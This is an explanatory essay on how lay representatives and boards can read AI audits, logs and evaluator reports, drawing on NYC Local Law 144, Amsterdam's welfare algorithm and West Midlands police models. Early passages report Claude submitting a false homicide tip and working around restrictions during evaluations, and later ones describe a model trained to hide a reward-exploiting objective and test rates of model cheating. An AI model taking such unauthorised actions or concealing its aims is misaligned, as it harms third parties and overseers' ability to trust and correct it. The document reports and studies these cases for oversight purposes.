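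On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

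The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Two days after notifying them, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups this incident with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around a restriction. Anthropic considers the incidents' real-world impact minimal. Outsiders cannot easily check that assessment because Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

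Searching logs is difficult even for the company that holds them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of everything a model did in a run, and found three incidents. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. This led them to a fourth incident, from January.

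Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Someone who read 1,000 of the 481 million transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about one chance in 120,000 of seeing any of the four.

A representative could not do this by hand, and would have to rely on the company to choose what to search for and what to count as serious. But an agent's actions often leave a second record with the recipient. If the courier firm used an agent to message couriers about their shifts, the couriers' union could ask members to forward any message that seemed wrong, and then ask the firm for the matching logs. The Philadelphia police had such a record from the day the tip arrived, but it was in a spam folder, where they had no reason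 to look.

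## What can a lay reader learn from an audit report?

Few representatives could search a company's logs themselves, but with an audit they don't have to. A specialist examines the system and reports the findings, sometimes in a single table. The specialist first has to replace a broad question, such as whether a score treats couriers fairly, with one they can answer with data. They choose which groups to compare, which outcome to count, which records to use and what result would be worrying. Each choice can change the findings, so a reader who sees only the findings has to trust the specialist's choices.

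A lay reader can rarely redo the analysis, but needs no technical training to ask who chose the scope, what the auditor had access to, what the report leaves out and who could edit the text.

### One number from New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The audits cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

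The main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects each group:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

The law does not cover shift bookings, but the formula works for them too. At the invented courier firm, 20 per cent of carers and 36.6 per cent of other couriers booked first. The impact ratio for carers is therefore 20 ÷ 36.6 = 0.55, which means they booked first a little over half as often as their colleagues.

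US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance*. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.55 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

An auditor could also get much more reassuring figures from the same courier score without making a mistake. Suppose 140 of the 400 couriers are women, including 60 of the 80 carers, and being a carer affects men and women equally. Suppose also that 36 carers and 164 others score above the median, the score that half the couriers exceed. Finally, suppose three other firms of the same size use the same software, and carers there book first about as often as anyone else.

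| What the auditor compares | Lower rate | Higher rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers and others who booked first | 20% | 36.6% | 0.55 |
| Women and men who booked first | 29.3% | 35.4% | 0.83 |
| Carers and others who scored above the median | 45% | 51.3% | 0.88 |
| Carers and others who booked first, all four firms together | 30.3% | 34.0% | 0.89 |

Only the first ratio is below 0.8. Comparing women with men makes the harm look smaller because most of the women at this firm are not carers. The median is the wrong cutoff because the firm gives early booking to the top third, not the top half. Yet New York's rules require auditors to use the median for software that produces scores. The rules also let an employer rely on data pooled from several users of the same product if the employer contributes its own data. Pooling can hide a problem at one firm when the other firms have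 good results.

### What the ratio leaves out

Local Law 144 audits do not cover age or disability. An applicant exposed the age limits that iTutorGroup allegedly applied when she changed her birth date, but such an audit would not have reported results by age.

The ratios also don't measure accuracy. Software that chose people at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, but no employer should use it. The ratios also depend on the firm's records being right. An auditor who trusted the courier firm's attendance log would calculate the ratio correctly, but from scores that included the 12 couriers' false absences.

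Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the version of the firm with 40 couriers, two of the eight carers and 11 of the other 32 might be in the top third, who book first. That gives carers a ratio of 0.73. If one more carer and one fewer colleague were in the top third, carers would be ahead. To avoid such figures, the city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This makes statistical sense, but it removes the people whom a rare fault is most likely to affect without anyone noticing. For example, the two couriers with names in a non-Latin script could be left out, because they are only 0.5 per cent of the workforce in the larger version of the firm.

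The ratio between two groups' approval rates can also look good when nearly everyone is approved. If an agency approves 95 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.95, but people in the second group are twice as likely to be refused. For a benefit that most people receive, a representative should ask for the refusal rates too.

The law leaves many other choices to auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out some past data, such as particular periods, but must disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Their firm sells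 software for these audits, so they have reason to know the weaknesses, and perhaps to want a more demanding law.

### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what an ordinary job seeker could find out from these audits. In October and November 2023 they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After further checks and a survey of the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13.

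They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers can use the same product and reach opposite conclusions because one gives the score more weight. A missing report might mean that an employer has no such software, thinks it is exempt, has not yet found an auditor or has hidden a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

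Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it matters to any representative who receives no audit report. A works council that asks for an audit and is told none was required has the same problem. The council should ask for a written explanation that includes how staff use the score.

The reports that employers published were nearly all favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors have some interest in making the problem sound common, but employers do have a reason to withhold unfavourable audits. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination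 case.

The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they found one that had taken down its report before the study began. An archived copy included ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the employer did not reply when they asked about it. It may have removed the report because it had stopped using the software in New York.

Even the published reports had gaps. Under the 2 per cent rule, auditors had left out a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups, and one report had no results by race. Another employer published its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its software.

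Readers also have to take the auditor's independence on trust, since the employer normally picks and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Hiring software is very different from factory pollution, but a works council that can influence only one thing about an audit might do well to ask for a say in who carries it out.

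Wright and colleagues think the main benefit of Local Law 144 could be that it makes employers measure their results and ask whether they need the software. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

### When officials check the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one.

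DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. When Wright and colleagues wrote, the department had no power to start investigations itself, so enforcement depended on complaints. Few applicants are likely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did not properly review the bias audits.

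The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and in January 2026 DLA Piper advised employers to expect stricter enforcement. More employers may publish audits as a result. Even if every required audit were published, they would still leave out age and disability unless the city changed what audits must cover.

### Understanding the measure

Wright and colleagues collected audit reports, which were mostly tables with little explanation. The law does not even require an employer to say that a lower ratio means a bigger gap between groups.

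Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, used two surveys, of 147 and 349 people, to test whether people understand such measures. The first was about demographic parity, a rule that requires equal selection rates for different groups, which is the same as an impact ratio of 1. Participants had to apply the rule, not just say whether they understood it. Those who rated their machine learning expertise highly did no better than the rest, although very few claimed to be experts. People with a poorer understanding of the rule also tended to object to it less. So when a company consults its staff on a fairness measure, a lack of complaints does not show that they agree with it.

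The newer dashboard experiment by Verheyden and colleagues had more encouraging results, because most people could pick out the worst-off group without understanding the measures well. A representative reading a Local Law 144 report has a similar task and could probably find the lowest ratio in a table, but it is harder to know what that ratio proves. Auditors could help by writing results as counts, such as "20 out of every 100 carers booked first, compared with 37 out of every 100 other couriers." They could also give the number of people in each group, so that readers can see when a ratio is based on eight couriers.

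### What an auditor can see

Most employers rent their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the model or its training data. This lack of access may not matter much for calculating an impact ratio, which requires only results, but it makes it much harder to determine what the model has learned to do.

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, which is software that grades a model's answers during training. They gave it these beliefs by training it on invented documents about the quirks of reward models. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it does not belong. The model then wrote answers to suit these quirks, including quirks it had never been rewarded for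 exploiting, and avoided admitting what it was doing.

Four teams who did not know about the hidden objective had three days to investigate the model. Three teams could examine its internal numbers and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer can, and did not discover the objective.

With only four teams, the experiment cannot show how much each kind of access helped, and the fourth team might have succeeded with more time or luck. But if each team had written a one-page report for a works council, three would have described a model with a hidden objective, and the fourth could honestly have reported finding none. The council would need to know what each team had been able to examine before deciding which report to believe.

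An auditor who reports "We found no evidence of harm" should therefore always say where they looked. A careful auditor will also state how large a problem the tests could have missed, since even 100 random tests would probably miss the courier firm's defect with names.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Boards, officials and the public rely on similar reports about the most advanced AI models, which few outsiders can examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

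The evaluator with the most access is METR, a non-profit. Six of its staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot block publication but can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

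A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Transluce, published its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk team | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of past runs, for six weeks |
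| Who decides on more access | Staff may share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI |
| What the company can have removed | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks a removal was justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected its conclusions |

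Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing about them from this pilot. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, but Transluce takes no payment for the work, which avoids one of the problems with the Indian pollution audits.

Another of the four, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce itself says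 its access is not comparable to an employee's.

These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, where a lay reader would see it.

### A conclusion without its evidence

Good terms do not guarantee that readers will see the evidence. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

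Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much wider power than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

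A company's own summary can mislead even when every word is defensible. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

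The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader of the public version could easily have pictured a much lower figure. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which nobody could have concluded from the public wording alone.

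Evaluators can help readers by showing how a review changed. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated the company's revisions, with an appendix on the differences. A works council could similarly ask for the auditor's first draft or a list of the changes the employer requested.

British MPs have tried to get the missing evidence on research speed. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December because the removed material could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason to withhold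 material from the public does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

Byrne has the stronger argument in principle, and the EU Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in C-203/22. Anthropic's worry still has some basis, because every extra reader makes a leak more likely. The committee might also gain less than it hopes, because MPs are unlikely to find the evidence clear if METR's specialists found it ambiguous. They could at least check that the published conclusions do not go beyond the evidence.

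More audits are planned in the United States. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. An auditor hired on the last day would have a month before the committee's deadline, so some board members may review compliance before they have any findings to read.

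### What one rate per model can show

An evaluator can also publish a single number for each model, which is far easier to read than a long report with passages missing. Suppose a company tests three AI models on tasks in 25 scenarios, runs each scenario many times and publishes how often each model cheated.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| A | 1% |
| B | 4% |
| C | 60% |

A lay reader can safely conclude that model C cheated far more than model A in these tests.

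Model B's rate is harder to interpret. If the company ran all 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. An employer could manage the first model by keeping it away from one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second.

The rate also depends on what counts as cheating and how well the tester can spot it. In the tests described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Another language model checks the record of each run for such behaviour. The institute tested this monitor against examples that people had identified, but warns that the monitor may miss some cases and treats its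 figures as lower bounds. A model whose cheating is hard to recognise could therefore get a lower rate than one that cheats more obviously.

A reader also cannot predict how often a model will cheat at work by multiplying its rate of cheating in the tests by the number of tasks. The test scenarios may tempt a model to cheat much more than an appeal over a missed shift does, or in quite different ways. So if the courier firm used model A to handle 1,000 appeals a month, a test rate of 1 per cent would not mean that the firm should expect ten cases of cheating. The works council would learn more from the results for each scenario and the full records of a few runs, which would show whether anything in the tests resembled deciding a courier's appeal.

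## What have lay boards and public officials noticed when they reviewed AI systems?

In the autumn of 2021, civil servants in Amsterdam presented a plan to the city's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. They wanted to use an algorithm to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The Council advised them to drop the plan. The city went ahead, but abandoned the algorithm two years later after a live pilot.

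### Smart Check and the Participation Council

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped that its algorithm, Smart Check, would flag fewer people and be right more often.

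Smart Check was a model trained on 3,400 past investigations. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out sex and nationality and chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how much each fact adds to a score.

According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, staff showed the Council the algorithm's purpose, data and parameters, an analysis of bias, and how caseworkers' jobs would change. This was far more than Foodinho first gave the unions in Palermo. After two more meetings, the Council advised stopping the experiment in March 2022. It objected that the model, which then used year of birth, treated age as a sign of fraud. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch a few irregularities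 and using algorithms on citizens without democratic control.

The Council wrote in its letter that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, which supports a statistical objection as well as a moral one. Suppose a tool catches 80 per cent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would flag 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and 97 of the 970 honest ones, so about four in five of the people it flagged would be honest. People can make this objection without seeing the model. The city could fairly reply that Smart Check looked for any serious error, not just fraud, and that its caseworkers were already sending many honest people to investigators.

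The city removed year of birth and some other inputs but carried on. In May 2022, two months after the Council's letter, its analysts tested the model on recent applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
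| Share of applicants with sound applications who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against people without Dutch nationality. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because those who were flagged were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing wrong. The city decided to equalise the second row, so that needless investigations would fall evenly on each group. Benefit recipients could have debated that choice without doing any calculations, but the Council had stopped taking part by the time these results came in.

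The analysts retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight than others. For example, among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that retraining widened this gap. A city spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

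In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The journalists report that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports suspects the cut-off was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

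The city gives a more favorable account than the journalists, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their code and the underlying totals. But they could not see individual records, so they wrote the tests, and the city ran them and sent back the counts. The journalists had to trust those counts, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

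Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Council, told the journalists that the Council had opposed the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate, and had always said that the existing system discriminated too.

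### Was the Council right for the right reasons?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the whole Council would never have supported Smart Check. Van der Vliet agrees that members distrusted it from the start. If they would have rejected any algorithm of this kind, their rejection is little evidence that they could tell a bad one from a good one. A study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* suggests that such opposition is hard to overcome, since even a right of appeal raised the recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

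But the Council also specifically criticized the use of age, and the city accepted the criticism. The city recorded no objections about nationality, sex or parenthood, where the tests later found problems. The Council seems to have been right about the general danger without identifying the groups that the model would treat worst.

Reviewers with more technical knowledge were less cautious. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project, and De Koning found the consultations encouraging. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, came closest to predicting the trouble. He warned that equalising results by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that these biases would be hard to find.

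A favorable assessment can also stay on record after the evidence stops supporting it. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. But it still describes the model as fairer than the old method on almost all sensitive characteristics, and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. It does not give the pilot's results, so a reader who relied on the entry could easily conclude that the city had abandoned a successful system.

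### Police models in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police in England has submitted its data projects to an ethics committee since 2019. Its volunteer members include data scientists and lawyers as well as lay people, so the committee's reviews show what a mixed group notices. Members read briefing papers, question the developers at quarterly meetings and publish most of their advice, which the chief constable can ignore. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on the committee's papers and interviews with 26 people. Marion Oswald chairs the committee, but Northumbria University states that other members of the team did the interviews and analysis.

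In November 2019 the committee considered Most Serious Violence, a model that was supposed to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the developers called the model nearly ready for use. They listed the police data behind it, explained how they had tested it on cases not used to train it, and reported the recommendations of a reviewer from outside the project. They also argued that the police should use it partly because a system of oversight and challenge already existed. That system included the committee, which had not approved the model.

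A police representative told Oswald and colleagues that members kept objecting that a 54 per cent success rate was not good enough. The committee rejected the model because of this figure. The developers then found a mistake in their own code. According to a March 2020 briefing quoted by Futurism, the mistake affected how they had defined the training data, and the true success rate was much lower. The outside reviewer had suggested several technical improvements, but none of those listed in the briefing concerned this mistake.

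The representative said that the police shelved the project partly because of the committee. A later paper, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022), attributes the pause to the use of predictive analytics. Beyond a corrected program, the committee had wanted to know whether police records contain enough relevant information to predict violence at all.

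Another exchange shows how a technical answer can confuse a reader who has understood the numbers. Developers had built a model to find signs of modern slavery in police reports. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) papers, a member took the test results to mean that the model would find about 60 cases in 100, and worried about the rest. The developers replied that 60.6 per cent was the recall, the share of real cases that a model finds, and that the model missed 17.02 per cent of them.

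The two figures cannot describe the same group, because a model that finds 60.6 per cent of real cases must miss the other 39.4 per cent. The 17.02 per cent may be a share of all the reports in the test, including those unrelated to slavery. The member's concern was sound, and the reply made missed cases look less than half as common as they were.

The committee supported the slavery model with minor changes. It also asked the developers to give future results as numbers of people, stating how many the model would identify in a given population, how many of those it would identify wrongly, and how many it would miss.

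That format would have helped with a third model, which estimates whether a known offender will go on to commit high-harm crime. An internal evaluation of the model, which the committee received in November 2022, reported an accuracy of 0.92. It also gave a precision of 0.38, meaning that only 38 per cent of the people it flagged went on to commit such crimes. Precision had fallen since the first tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment from the committee on the fall in the minutes of that meeting or later ones. Together with the evaluation's other two rates, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 offenders:

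| | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Go on to commit high-harm crime | 54 |
| Flagged by the model | 107 |
| Flagged correctly | 41 |
| Flagged wrongly | 66 |
| Missed by the model | 13 |

A model that flagged nobody would be right about 946 of these 1,000 people, so it would be more accurate than the real one. Someone who sees "0.92" is unlikely to realise this, but the 66 people flagged wrongly are much harder to overlook.

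The same committee showed more interest in measurement at other times. In July 2019, members asked which cut-offs the developers had tried and how they had tested the predictions (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2019). In later advice, members worried that a stalking model would accuse the wrong people and miss unusual offenders (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2023). They ran out of time and asked for another meeting.

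The committee also changed what went into the offender model. The police removed records of stops and searches that had found nothing, because members feared that these reflected whom officers chose to stop. A police representative said the model was just as accurate without them. When members asked whether the remaining inputs could reveal someone's ethnicity, the developers tested this and reported that the inputs could not.

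The committee had more trouble finding out what the police would do with a model's results. Members complained in July 2021 that they could not judge a model's ethics without knowing how officers would use it, and interviewees said that projects often did not come back to the committee after launch. Members also could not check the records that went into the models. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) describe a reprimand that the UK's data protection regulator had given the force over errors in its data. The committee learned that a tool might be assessing people partly on information about somebody else. The chair pointed out that this affected projects the committee had already reviewed.

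### Reviewers who could not get the facts

A 2018 law set up New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force to recommend how city agencies should manage their algorithms, but gave it no power to make them disclose which ones they used. In April 2019, two of its academic members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the city council that they lacked the information about real systems they needed to do the job. The task force's report that November recommended general procedures and a central body to oversee them. The task force did not debate error rates or assess whether any particular system was harming anyone.

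In 2023, San Diego's police proposed installing about 500 streetlight cameras with software that reads number plates. The city's Privacy Advisory Board, a group of volunteers, opposed the plan, partly because it thought the police had left too many questions unanswered. The board could recognise that it had been told too little, but all it could do about the missing information was recommend refusal. The city council approved the cameras anyway.

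Meta set up its Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about what people may post. In 2021, after ruling on Donald Trump's suspension, the Board asked Meta for more information about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Meta replied that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. That September The Wall Street Journal reported, based on leaked documents, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board then said that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming". Lack of expertise did not explain the Board's difficulty, since its members include law professors, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark.

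Meta gave the Board more information for a full review, which the Board published in December 2022. The Board thought the programme served Meta's business interests more than human rights. It also noticed that posts under cross-check stayed up for more than five days on average while they waited for a decision, even if they broke the rules, and that Meta had no data to show whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate. The Board had been no better than anyone else at guessing the size of the programme from Meta's summary, but it asked good questions about performance once it had figures.

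### What inspectors found at Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority can demand documents, visit offices and examine the software instead of relying on a company's summary. It has fined Foodinho twice.

The authority issued the first fine, of €2.6 million, in 2021 after investigating the system that scored couriers and assigned their work. It found that Foodinho recorded couriers' positions every 15 seconds, although the company's notice to them described location tracking only in general terms. It also found that Foodinho had not made sure its scoring results were accurate or given couriers a proper way to contest them.

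The authority opened another investigation after a courier died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the company sent an automatic message closing his account for breaking its terms. The investigation led to the €5 million fine in 2024. Inspectors found that the app passed couriers' locations to other companies. It collected them while running in the background and, until August 2023, even when couriers were not using it at all. Couriers could not have learned this from the screen, and a description of how the app assigned orders would have given a union no reason to suspect it.

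Inspection also has limits. The second investigation began only after a death, and found serious breaches at a company the same authority had fined three years earlier. An inspector may also be better placed to find out what a system does with data than to decide whether a city or an employer should use the system.

### Does the pattern come from lay people or from what they see?

Lay bodies might be expected to be good at questioning a system's purpose, its proportionality and its treatment of neglected groups, but poor at catching errors of measurement. The list of who found what gives this some support:

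| Problem | Who found it | What they were examining |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check treated age as a sign of fraud | Participation Council | A presentation of the inputs |
| Smart Check wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants | City analysts | Results for real applications |
| Smart Check wrongly flagged more parents | Journalists | Totals from tests on real applications |
| The violence model had a coding error | Its developers | Their own code and data |
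| Fruitless searches could bias the offender model | West Midlands committee | A list of data sources |
| The offender model's precision fell | Police analysts | Results over several months |
| Foodinho's app tracked couriers who were not using it | Data protection authority | The company's systems |

The two lay or mixed bodies in the table found problems with the choice of inputs, and people with technical training found the errors. But the reviewers also had different material, and not even a statistician could have found the coding error in a briefing paper. Deloitte's approval of Smart Check and the outside review of the violence model suggest that experts also miss things when they review a system before it has been properly tested.

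The fall in the offender model's precision is better evidence that boards struggle with measurement, because the committee had the figure and apparently did not comment on it. But one committee member drew the right conclusion from the slavery model's recall, and Meta's Oversight Board noticed that the company was not measuring accuracy. Neither body consists only of lay people, so these examples show that a board can ask about errors, but they don't show that benefit recipients would have done so without help.

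The claim about neglected groups is the weakest part of the hypothesis. The Participation Council noticed the use of age, but the record of its objections does not mention parents. It reviewed the plan before anyone had results for separate groups, and it was no longer involved when those results became available. If the city had gone back to the Council after the first tests, a member could have asked how often the model wrongly flagged people with children. Nobody needs training in statistics to ask that, and the city was able to answer it when journalists asked.

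## How far do experts, training and AI assistants close the gap?

Amsterdam's Participation Council learned about Smart Check from the civil servants who were building it, and the West Midlands committee questioned the developers. Representatives with their own specialist would depend less on developers' explanations. Some European laws let representatives bring in a specialist, unions have begun to train their officials, and anyone can now ask a chatbot for explanations.

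### Rights to an expert

Under section 80(3) of Germany's Works Constitution Act, a works council may call in an expert if it needs one to do its job. Employers can dispute that need, but since 2021 they have not been able to do so when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides must still agree on the person, the task and the fee. If the employer refuses, the council has to go to the labour court.

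In France, the elected committee in a company with at least 50 employees may appoint an expert when the employer plans to introduce any new technology. If it does, the committee normally has two months instead of one to give its opinion.

The EU's Platform Work Directive lets platform workers' representatives get help from an expert "of their choice". The platform must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate, according to Wray's guide for unions, *The Platform Work Directive* (2026). Governments may limit how often representatives can request an expert, as long as the help remains effective.

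| | Germany | France | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When representatives can use an expert | When they assess the introduction or use of AI | When the employer plans to introduce new technology | When the platform consults them about introducing or substantially changing an automated system |
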